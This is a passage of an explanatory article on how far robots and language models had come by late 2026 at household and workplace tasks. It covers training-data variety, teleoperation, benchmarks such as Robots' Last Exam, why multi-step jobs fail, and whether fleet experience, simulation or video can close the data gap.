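To test how much the variety of homes mattered, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of different examples the same for each version. Average performance on four chores in mock kitchens and bedrooms generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control version trained in the test rooms.

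With enough variety in their training, the robots hardly benefited from practising in the room where they had to work. For simple tidying, this takes far less robot experience than Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years might suggest. However, the robots' match with the control does not show that they perform as well as a person, and Physical Intelligence said π0.5 often made mistakes in both its choice of steps and its movements.

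The other sources of data turned out to be essential. A version that skipped them did much worse, even when it had trained in the test rooms. In another test, the robot had to move a particular object to the right place, and its success rates were:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
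| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better with unfamiliar kinds of object than with familiar ones, perhaps because the unfamiliar ones were easier to grip. Comparing the rows is still informative. Web data made almost no difference for familiar kinds of object but added 20 points for unfamiliar ones, so pictures and text partly made up for the robot's lack of experience handling them. Leaving out data from fixed arms lowered performance the most, even though those robots could not move around a room and had different bodies from the ones tested.

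### Teaching a robot to use an air fryer

π0.5 did familiar chores in new places. Its successor π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe, could also do some chores that nobody had deliberately taught it.

The main change was that the team labelled each recording for speed, quality and mistakes. π0.7 learned from clumsy attempts and failures as well as good demonstrations. When the robot is in use, the engineers ask for top quality and no mistakes. Without the labels, adding poor recordings could make the model worse at folding laundry, but with the labels it kept improving. A second model can also give π0.7 a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, for example with the fridge door open.

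Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on 14 sets of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each set had three to six instructions, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill, and the model followed them much more often than π0.5 did. Across all the experiments, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had trained on. On new tasks, or tasks it had trained on only with other robots, it succeeded 60 to 80% of the time.

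In one test, the team asked for rubbish to go in the tub and dirty dishes in the bin, the opposite of what always happened in the training data. π0.7 managed this much better than earlier models, which tended to sort the items as in the training data. However, π0.7 had the advantage of an explicit instruction, and the computer agents that Singh and colleagues studied also did much better once someone had told them what had changed.

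For a harder test, the team asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a coach talked it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then used the coach's instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the steps. After that, the robot could load the air fryer alone about as well as it had with the coach, although nobody had recorded any new movements.

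An early version of the air-fryer test succeeded 5% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. After a researcher spent about half an hour improving the wording of the instructions, the rate rose to 95%. The robot could evidently make most of the necessary movements already but could not select the right ones without better instructions.

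It is less clear how new the task was. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the team searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and some data from a different robot in a public collection. None looked much like the test. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks are new, and suggest the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations.

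People also combine old skills to do new tasks. An adult who has never used an air fryer knows about drawers, ovens and hot food, and could probably load one without help. π0.7 needed a coach, so people still have an advantage here. But the coach gave the robot the missing knowledge in a few sentences, much as one person teaches another, and the company can copy the result to other robots.

### People and a model at the controls of the same robot

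The closest comparison with people used a robot with two UR5e arms, which are large, heavy and normally used for industrial work. Physical Intelligence had plenty of recordings of smaller robots folding laundry but none of this robot doing it. π0.7 still folded T-shirts with it. To grip the cloth, operators of the small robot often tilt its gripper and pin the fabric against the table, whereas π0.7 brought the larger gripper straight down, which suits the longer arms better.

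Ai and colleagues then asked ten of the company's most experienced operators to fold shirts by teleoperating the same robot. The operators had spent an average of 375 hours controlling various robots. They had plenty of experience with the small robot but had never folded a shirt with the large one. Each made three attempts, without practicing first. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. When partly folded shirts also counted, the operators completed 90.9% of the task on average and π0.7 completed 85.6%.

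The operators and the model used the same robot, had the same time limit and scoring, and started with a shirt flat on the table. Their experience was also fairly well matched, since both knew how to fold shirts with the small robot and neither had done it with the large one. However, some of the operators may have used the large robot for other tasks, and the model had trained on recordings of that robot doing other things.

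The test compared the model with human operators who had to fold a shirt using a pair of heavy robot arms with imprecise grippers. Nearly anyone can fold a shirt by hand, but the operators could not use their own fingers. They could, however, learn from their first attempt before making the second and third, while the model stayed the same throughout.

Thirty attempts are also too few to show that the two were equally good. If the true human success rate were 80%, the standard error would be

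√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 7 percentage points,

so a real difference of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The result is still striking, because the people brought decades of handling cloth to the task and gained no clear advantage from it.

### What robots could do in early 2026

Physical Intelligence chose its own tests, so a wider survey is useful. Rivière and Denain reviewed the public evidence for a range of tasks in February 2026, two months before π0.7 came out:

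| Task | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In production | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Done in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits in the lab | Robots had done parts of the job, but none had done all of it |
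| Watering plants | Serious limits in the lab | Spills, and water poured on leaves |
| Taking out the rubbish | Serious limits in the lab | No robot had removed a bag from an indoor bin or closed it |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad |

The warehouse robots have an easier job than household robots because their surroundings stay the same and the company can design the warehouse around them. Folding towels for businesses is also easier than folding a family's laundry, because towels are much more alike. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten businesses in three months, and 99% passed the quality check.

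Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain think this slowness matters less than it seems, because a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. They see transfer to new tasks and places as the main obstacle. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing a task it had trained for, in a place it had trained in. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions, but even there nobody had tested harder changes, such as dried food on a plate or a nearly full dishwasher.

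Part of the table was soon out of date. In April, π0.7 took a full bag out of a kitchen bin and put in a new one, but left the full bag on the floor beside the bin.

### Thirty homes, and a person in a headset

In September 2026, the company Figure ran the largest test in unfamiliar homes. It tested humanoid robots running its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not trained on Figure's data about human behaviour.

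Figure counted only whole tasks, which is a much stricter standard than giving credit for each step. If a chore has five steps and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the whole chore in only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of attempts. To finish 95% of such chores, it would have to get each step right about 99% of the time. Most adults could make a bed in a stranger's house nearly every time, so the human lead on whole chores is probably still around 40 points. The rise from 9% to 56% supports Goldberg's view of what will shrink it, since the added experience made most of the difference.

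*A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) calls generalising to unfamiliar homes the "holy grail" of robotics. Tests by outsiders have given lower scores than Figure's 56%. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found robots failing about 88% of household tasks. *Robotics & physical AI* (AIAIAI.FYI) reports that π0.5 scored 20.5% on MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark. These scores come from different tasks and robots, so comparing them with Figure's does not show how fast robots are improving.

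Outside testing is also expensive, because someone has to provide a robot and put everything back after each attempt. RoboArena divides the work among volunteers who compare pairs of models. But itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that signed up as judges often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, in 2025 and promised the first deliveries for 2026. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month to rent. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reports that at launch 1X staff would do most of the chores by teleoperation, and that the recordings would help train the robot. When the Wall Street Journal tried NEO, the robot was slow, made many mistakes and did nothing on its own.

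1X had promised that its NEO humanoid would work autonomously in 2026. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, doubted this and had yet to see any humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish. In August 2026, the first American customers were still waiting for delivery, which was due by the end of the year, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that a person in a virtual-reality headset still controlled NEO.

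1X is open about its operators, but many robot videos don't make clear whether a person is in control. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from Figure, included a statement that the robot was acting by itself. Five did not specify whether it was, and none indicated when a person was in control. A viewer who mistakes a teleoperated robot for an autonomous one credits the robot with skill that comes from the operator's accumulated learning.

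Physical Intelligence's models are further along in business than in homes. The company quotes a partner whose order-packing robots succeeded more often with each new model, but which still had a remote team to step in when the robots got stuck. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that has let other companies use the latest models since October. These companies upload recordings from their own robots and train the model further, so a new job still usually requires new data. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "real-world robotic applications are not easy".

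### Is experience what robots lack?

Teleoperation can also be used to test whether robots mainly lack experience, because the operator has a lifetime of experience with homes. If a teleoperated robot still does badly, the cause must be something other than inexperience. In The Wall Street Journal's test, NEO was slow and clumsy even with a person controlling it, which suggests that much of its difficulty has other causes.

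If people folding shirts by hand succeed almost every time, working through the large robot lowered the operators' success rate by roughly 20 percentage points. Replacing the operators with π0.7 lowered it very little further. For this task, the robot's body and controls seem to have been a bigger obstacle than any lack of experience in the model. The operators would probably have done better with practice, though, so some of the 20-point drop reflects unfamiliar controls rather than poor hardware.

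The air fryer gives the opposite result. The model's main problem there was not knowing what to do, whereas any of those operators could presumably have worked out how to load the fryer with the same robot and no coach.

Touch is the part of the hardware that people overlook most. Someone washing a wine glass feels it start to slip and tightens their grip before they see it move. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) reports that 1X has given its NEO robot new hands that sense touch and control their force, but that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

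Some robots have done surprisingly well without touch. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of chores for robots told Scientific American that he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after more demonstrations. This supports Goldberg and counts against the idea that touch is indispensable. But the company's robots averaged only about 52% across his challenges, and the robot that turned the key was about five times slower than a person. Cameras may sometimes be enough for these jobs, but people do them dependably because they have a sense of touch.

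Hardware and experience are also hard to separate, because poor hardware makes experience harder to collect. An operator can't demonstrate a delicate grip with a clumsy gripper, and a robot without touch sensors can't record how the grip felt. Physical Intelligence found its large robot hard to teleoperate, which makes good recordings harder to get. Better hands would therefore improve the training data as well as the robot. Battery life is a simpler limit, and more data won't remove it. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that NEO runs for four hours on a charge.

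Reliability, often listed as a separate obstacle, may also be partly a matter of experience, since robots are most reliable where they meet the least variety. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, after training for exactly that kind of work. A household robot that did ten different chores a day with 95% success would fail about once every two days. Whether its owner kept it would depend on how serious the failures were, since a broken glass matters more than a badly folded towel.

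## Language models put in control of robot bodies

Physical Intelligence and Figure train their models on recordings of robots and people doing chores. Another approach is to connect a general-purpose language model, such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, to a robot and let it choose the movements. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about kitchens and many pictures of them. If that training carries over to physical action, the shortage of robot recordings matters less than Goldberg thinks.

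### Anthropic's tests in July 2026

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, connected twelve language models to a range of robot bodies. Anthropic published the study in July. In simulation, the bodies included simple devices such as a pendulum to balance, an arm with seven joints, a four-legged robot with 12 and a humanoid with 29. The team also tried some models on a real four-legged robot. There were four levels of control:

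| Level of control | What the language model does |
|---|---|
| Direct | Chooses each motor force or, for the arm, each small movement of the gripper |
| Written controller | Writes a program that reads the sensors and moves the robot |
| Trained controller | Sets up the rewards and training for a small neural network, which then moves the robot |
| Supervision | Gives commands to a ready-made controller, or accepts, edits or replaces the movements it proposes |

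Language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot arm directly. The tests used 40 kitchen tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of its attempts (11 out of 200), and many models completed none. Claude Opus 4.6 reached and gripped objects more often than older Claude models, but it usually failed before completing the task.

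No model ever got the humanoid up from the floor, whether it controlled the robot directly, wrote a controller or trained one. Toddlers can stand up, so the result fits Moravec's observation that machines struggle with physical skills that small children have. But people don't consciously choose a force for each muscle, and a person who had to type in a number for each of the robot's 29 joints would probably fail too.

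The models did much better when they supervised a ready-made controller, which is closer to how people use their own bodies. They could steer the four-legged robot through simple navigation tasks when a controller handled the walking. Even older language models completed a fair share of the kitchen tasks when MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, proposed the arm's movements.

MolmoAct did even better alone, because the language models sometimes overruled it when it was right. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, overruling it was correct. Newer Claude models overruled it more often than older ones on these tasks, but only Mythos Preview completed a significant portion of them.

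### A pinball-like game no model had seen

Balancing a pendulum is a standard exercise, so the models' training data probably included solutions to it. Berman and colleagues therefore invented TwinFlipper, in which the model controls pinball flippers to keep a ball in the air for as long as possible. Small, controlled bounces keep the ball up much longer than the obvious strategy of hitting it hard.

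The models' first attempts were about equally good on average, though the older Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did very slightly better than most later models. When the models wrote programs to work the flippers, the newer ones improved much more on later attempts. This favours the reader in the pinball dispute who thought a machine would have to observe the unfamiliar table first, because even the better models needed trial runs.

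In another test, models had to plan a whole walk from a map, with no camera to correct their course. Practice runs helped in a simple L-shaped hallway, where Mythos Preview did well after a single example. But on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

### From July to November

The figures for direct control were soon out of date. In September, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks. The model chose where each gripper should go, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 specially trained robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same controls.

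GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks that depended on meaning. It arranged the largest number in 60% of attempts, compared with 5% for the best trained model. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which one trained model did 59% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the language models, which received a written description of each task and how it would be scored.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a much higher score of 81.9% on RoboDojo in October. The model could study recorded demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. With the same help, it exceeded 95% on harder versions of the LIBERO tasks. On real robots, without demonstrations, it picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, but failed all 11 times it tried to insert a plug.

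In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a real two-armed robot, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The best average score, which included partial credit for unfinished tasks, doubled about every 54 days between July and October. It had reached 48%, so it can double only once more on this test. GPT-6 Astra graded the attempts from video, although it was also one of the models tested.

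By late November, language models were also controlling the type of humanoid that none of them could get up off the floor in July. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at household and light industrial tasks in simulation. The tasks did not include getting up from the floor. Every model tested could walk the robot to a goal, and most could play a tune on a toy piano. But the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

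### Whole jobs in Robots' Last Exam

Most of these tests involve short tasks, but Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November 2026, tests whole jobs such as making a latte or scanning goods at a till. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) describes how the exam's creators selected 5,070 candidate tasks from a database of occupations and began rebuilding real workplaces in simulation. Each model starts with about as much information as a new employee and gets no step-by-step instructions. Nine models each tried 16 complete workflows once, across eight workplaces.

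In one version, the models controlled a camera and two free-floating grippers. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 2, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. In the other version, the models attempted the same workflows with a simulated two-armed mobile robot that had realistic joint limits, and none of them completed any.

With one run each, the ranking is uncertain. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally good, their six successes would still split five to one or more unevenly about one time in six. The zeros are much less likely to be bad luck, because nine models made 144 attempts between them.

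Fable 5.2's attempts took about five hours on average, compared with the few minutes a barista needs to make a latte, and used 54 million input tokens. Fable 5.2 used 38% of its requests to write code and handle files, for example to process a camera image so that it could see more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra used none of its requests for this, which may explain part of the difference between them.

A reference agent first completed every workflow to check that each was possible. It could read the simulator's internal data, so it had the exact location of everything. If it used the floating grippers, its success does not show that the two-armed robot could do the same jobs.

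The team also compared the simulation with real robots on three short tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote control programs, which the team refined in simulation and then ran unchanged on a real robot. The programs succeeded 85.6% of the time overall, and each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated water and bags behave realistically, but weaker evidence that a model that can make a latte in the simulator could make one in a café, where one bad pour might soak the equipment.

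Sina reports no human baseline. A fair one would have people work the same grippers, as in the shirt-folding test, while watching the same camera pictures as the models. People might be very slow under those conditions. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, October 2025), an older test of language models in charge of a robot, did include people. They scored 95% and the best model scored 40%, but models have improved a great deal since then.

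### Why good steps do not add up to a finished job

Robots' Last Exam also has 80 subtasks, each a single stage of a workflow. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 of them (48.75%) but only two whole workflows. GPT-6 Astra completed more than a fifth of the subtasks and no whole workflows.

Much of the gap arises because the risk of failure builds up with each step, as it does in household chores. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time finishes the whole job in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰).

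This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody corrects them. Correction makes an enormous difference. If the robot notices every failure and can try each step once more, with the same 90% chance, a step fails only when both tries do. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole job succeeds in

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

of attempts. But some mistakes are impossible to undo. If half of all failures are of this kind, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the whole job only about 57%.

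In Leet and colleagues' tests, Opus 5.5 squeezed the curved lid of a pen and shot it out of reach. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a robot that put away a laptop and hung up some headphones, then went back to straighten one earcup. It pulled the headphones off their stand and ran out of steps before it could hang them up again.

A robot can also retry only if it detects that it has failed. In one test, GPT-6 Astra treated a mug as hung on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. A person hanging a mug can feel whether the peg is supporting it.

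Each subtask in Robots' Last Exam starts from a correct state, but in a whole workflow the model has to continue from whatever state it left behind, so one failure can cause another. If it presses the coffee down badly, for example, the next stage will go wrong even if the model does that stage perfectly.

Dependence between subtasks can also increase the number of workflows a model finishes. If the 80 subtasks are spread evenly across the 16 workflows, each workflow has five. If Opus 5.5's success on each subtask were independent of the others, its 48.75% success rate would give it a 0.4875⁵ ≈ 2.8% chance of finishing a given workflow, and it would finish about 0.4 of the 16 on average. It finished two, which may be luck, but some workflows were probably easier than others at every stage.

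### Controls and eyesight

Changing how a model controls a robot can change the robot's success rate without changing what the model knows. In one set of RoboDojo tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 9.7% of the time when it set joint angles, 15.6% when it gave positions for the grippers and 18.1% when it gave directions and distances. With the software described in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), it successfully stacked blocks according to spoken or written instructions 100% of the time, compared with 40% when it controlled the grippers directly.

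Part of the apparent physical incompetence therefore comes from asking the model for the wrong kind of answer. Models do have some ability to control joints directly, and *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports a 20% success rate at this without any training on the tasks. Better controls would probably also help with the two-armed robot in Robots' Last Exam, but they would not be enough, since Fable 5.2 failed 11 of the 16 workflows even with floating grippers.

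Models also have trouble judging where things are. Berman and colleagues gave them a movable cursor that reported what was at any point in the gripper camera's picture and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate under direct control rose from 6% to 32% on ten of the kitchen tasks. Coloured maps of the same distances made little difference, so the models apparently needed numerical distances more than a better picture.

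Two mistakes with the real four-legged robot could have been avoided without any skill in motor control. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small rubbish bin was safely to one side, then walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

Newer models sometimes solve this problem themselves. GPT-6 Astra had to put a flower in a vase with a real two-armed robot, but the camera on the arm holding the flower could not see the vase's opening. The model moved the other arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. People who teleoperate robots rarely move an arm to get a better view because they can watch from where they stand, so a robot trained on their recordings has few examples to copy.

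### Slow thinking

The models in the July study were also at least 200 times too slow to balance the humanoid by direct control in real time. That would take about 83 commands a second, and they managed 0.2 to 0.4 without extended reasoning. But Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models generated their responses, so slowness does not explain why the humanoid stayed on the floor.

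Speed matters more outside simulation, where a robot can take half an hour to tidy a shelf but must react immediately to catch a falling glass. The fastest configuration that Leet and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-6 Astra, took about 1.1 minutes per subtask and cost $4.51. A slower model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, took about four minutes and cost 38 cents. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model completed one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks on one benchmark, with each success taking about 30 minutes and costing about $115.

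A fast controller can make up for some of this by handling balance and small movements while the language model decides what to do next. People divide the work similarly, since walking needs little thought.

### How much is missing experience?

Knowing what to do is seldom the main obstacle. The roboticist Benjie Holson pointed out in Scientific American that language models know the steps for making tea, and that putting them in order is the easy part. But a model can fail to use what it knows at the right moment. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold it by the handles, the model lifted the pot steadily with both hands. It had surely read about pot handles, so one sentence was enough, just as a coach's instructions were enough for π0.7 with the air fryer.

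Another way to test what a model knows is to have a person carry out its instructions. In *can claude teach me to make coffee*, a person followed Claude's instructions for making coffee, and a commenter counted three mistakes that Claude could not recover from without human help. Robot hardware can't explain these mistakes. This was one attempt with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is weak evidence about current models.

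A sentence of advice is unlikely to be enough for inserting a plug. People feel for the socket and ease off when the plug catches, and few could describe how hard they push. Failing all 11 attempts is what one would expect from a system that had only read about plugs, but a robot with poor sensors would fail in the same way.

Results from combining a language model with a robot model suggest that reading and practice teach different things. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a version of π0.5 trained for RoboDojo succeeded 6.9% of the time alone, and GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded 15.6% of the time. When π0.5 proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra corrected them, the two together succeeded 25.8% of the time. Also letting GPT-6 Astra study demonstrations raised this to 54.2%. In July, by contrast, supervision had made MolmoAct worse on familiar tasks, perhaps because MolmoAct was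 already good at them.

Demonstrations are a form of borrowed experience, so this result partly supports Goldberg. According to *Embodied First Exam* (2026), he also argues that robotics still needs classical engineering because robot data are scarce. The language models' successes fit that view too, since most relied on ordinary software to turn a gripper position into joint angles.

GPT-6 Astra's first results on RoboDojo are harder to reconcile with Goldberg's view. It outperformed 40 models trained on robot data, apparently without any robot training, though nobody outside OpenAI knows everything that went into its training. Playground found that language models that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots, but that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are much better with robots than their coding scores predict. Playground believes that their developers have started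 training them specifically for robots, though its data cannot confirm this. If Playground is right, the latest gains came from the kind of experience Goldberg said the models lacked.

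## Machines that keep learning after deployment

Any training that developers have given language models for robots took place before release. People also learn on the job. Whether the human advantage lasts therefore depends on how quickly machines can gather experience after deployment and whether they can retain it.

### How a robot learns from its own attempts

A robot that only copies demonstrations has trouble recovering from mistakes. If it grips a cup slightly off-centre, it ends up in a situation the demonstrations never covered, where a bigger mistake is more likely. Additional flawless demonstrations don't help much, because the people giving them rarely end up in such situations.

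In November 2025 Physical Intelligence released π∗0.6, a robot model that also learns from its own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the method, which works roughly like this:

1. The team trains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks. It also trains a smaller model, called a value function, to look at the scene and estimate how many steps remain until the job is done.
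2. The team trains the main model further on demonstrations of one job, such as making espresso.
3. The robot attempts the job hundreds of times. People record which attempts succeeded, and in some of them an operator takes over by teleoperation when the robot goes wrong.
4. The team retrains the value function on all the attempts so far and uses it to label each action as good or bad. The operator's corrections always count as good.
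5. The team retrains the main model on everything, including the bad actions, with the labels attached. When the robot goes back to work, the software asks the model for good actions.

The team can repeat the last three steps as often as it likes. The labels come from a quantity called the advantage, which in simplified form is

A = (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after) − (steps taken).

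Suppose the value function estimates that 100 steps remain. If it estimates 80 after the robot has taken ten steps, the advantage is 100 − 80 − 10 = 10, so the robot did better than expected. If it instead estimates 130, the advantage is −40. Actions count as good if their advantage is above a threshold set for each task.

A value function helps find the mistake that caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that can't fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle much earlier, so it should learn to change its grip rather than the way it pushes. A good value function lowers its estimate of how well the task will go as soon as the robot picks up the holder badly.

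### What practice added

Practice more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which Amin and colleagues tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

The robots did not need much practice. In one test, the team laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so this took at most about 67 hours of practice. Assembling cardboard boxes took more work. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and reached twice the original figure only after the second.

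The robot also made espresso for 13 hours. But Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said in The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine* that a person gave it a new instruction about every five minutes. When the robot spilled coffee grounds, it wiped them up because someone told it to clean the machine.

People also had to judge the attempts and set everything up again afterwards. The robot did not improve during its shift, because the team retrained the model only after collecting a batch of attempts, then sent it back to work. Each round of retraining started from the general model of step 1, which helped prevent the model from drifting over several rounds. The robot therefore retained what it learned in one round only because the team had kept the recordings.

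Recordings from commercial work can also help train robots. The company Weave uses robots to fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that adding Weave's recordings to the first phase of training cut repeated missed grips by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Weave, a business partner of Physical Intelligence, supplied these figures, but they are consistent with the results for π∗0.6.

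### A thousand robots and one 20-year-old

A person has had about 117,000 waking hours by the age of 20. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day log

1,000 × 20 × 365 = 7.3 million hours

a year, about 62 times as many. They would pass the 20-year-old's total in six days. Their owner could also train one model on all of it and copy the result to every robot, much as Waymo sends a fix to its whole fleet.

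All these hours would help the fleet learn about rare events. Something that happens once in 100,000 hours would happen to the fleet about 73 times a year, whereas a 20-year-old would have seen it about once in their life.

But more hours of data do not necessarily bring more variety. Levine gives the example of a robot arm that makes a million welds a month. Training on its recordings is unlikely to produce anything more capable than a robot that welds cars, which the company already has. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He reports that these data helped its robots learn to stack packages, a very different skill from sorting them. The data would be much less useful for teaching a robot to make a bed.

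Homes are more varied, but a robot that stays in one home soon sees most of what is there. If each of the thousand robots had its own home, it would spend 7,300 hours a year there. The household recordings for π0.5 averaged about four hours per home, and those recordings were enough for simple tidying in new homes. The robots would therefore probably learn more by moving between homes than by staying in one.

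Zhang and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a second environment adds anything new for an agent. They compare the observations and feedback the agent would get in each environment over a fixed number of steps, using whichever way of acting makes them differ most. If there is still no difference, the second environment is not new to the agent. A welding robot moved to an identical workstation would score zero, but a cook who switched from a gas hob to an induction hob would soon notice a difference.

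Children also make their own experience more varied by opening cupboards and dropping things to see what happens. Amin and colleagues admit that their robots explore very little and find new solutions mostly through random variation and human corrections.

### Can simulation and video replace robot data?

The time needed to close Goldberg's data gap depends heavily on the number of robots collecting data. If each of his 100,000 years means 8,760 hours of data, a thousand robots would collect about 830 years of data each year and need 120 years to close the gap. A hundred thousand robots would need just over a year. But nobody will keep that many robots running unless they do useful work, and making them useful takes data. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told the newsletter Understanding AI that this was a "chicken-and-egg problem". The newsletter reported in 2026 that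 the largest public dataset of robots performing tasks had only 3,500 hours.

Simulation is one way to deal with the shortage. Robots already learn to walk in simulators. After the equivalent of 1,000 years in a simulator, one of Skild's models could control a four-legged robot even when engineers had sawn its legs in half. Handling objects is harder to simulate. Goldberg points out that a grip depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that are difficult to measure, so an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail with an awkward grip that probably would not have worked in reality.

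Video is another option. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but flat footage does not show exactly how fingers move in three dimensions or how hard they press.

Levine has a more general objection to replacing robot data with substitutes. In an essay on what he calls the "sporks" of robotics, he argues that someone has to design the link between the substitute and the real thing, for example by deciding which gripper movement corresponds to a movement of a human hand. More capable models are better at telling the two apart, so less of what they learn from the substitute carries over. Hiding the differences also hides information the model could use. He therefore thinks substitutes can add to robot data but not replace it.

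In The Peterman Post, he compares a robot to a trainee pilot, who learns from a flight simulator because she already knows the real world it represents. A robot would likewise need physical experience first. He cites a project in which his colleagues added human video to models already trained on robot data. A model trained on little robot data represented human and robot actions quite separately, while one trained on plenty of data from many robots grouped actions by task, whether a human or a robot performed them.

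Replies to this argument weaken it to different degrees. A reader of Levine's essay pointed out that tennis players can build most of their skill through drills before they face strong opponents, so the question is how much real-world experience a learner needs. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a project at the Allen Institute for AI, told Understanding AI that enough variety could make up for imperfect simulation. His group generated 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 environments, and a real robot could then do simple jobs such as putting an apple on a plate. The group did not test tasks involving cloth, liquids or fitting one part into another, where Goldberg's objection is strongest.

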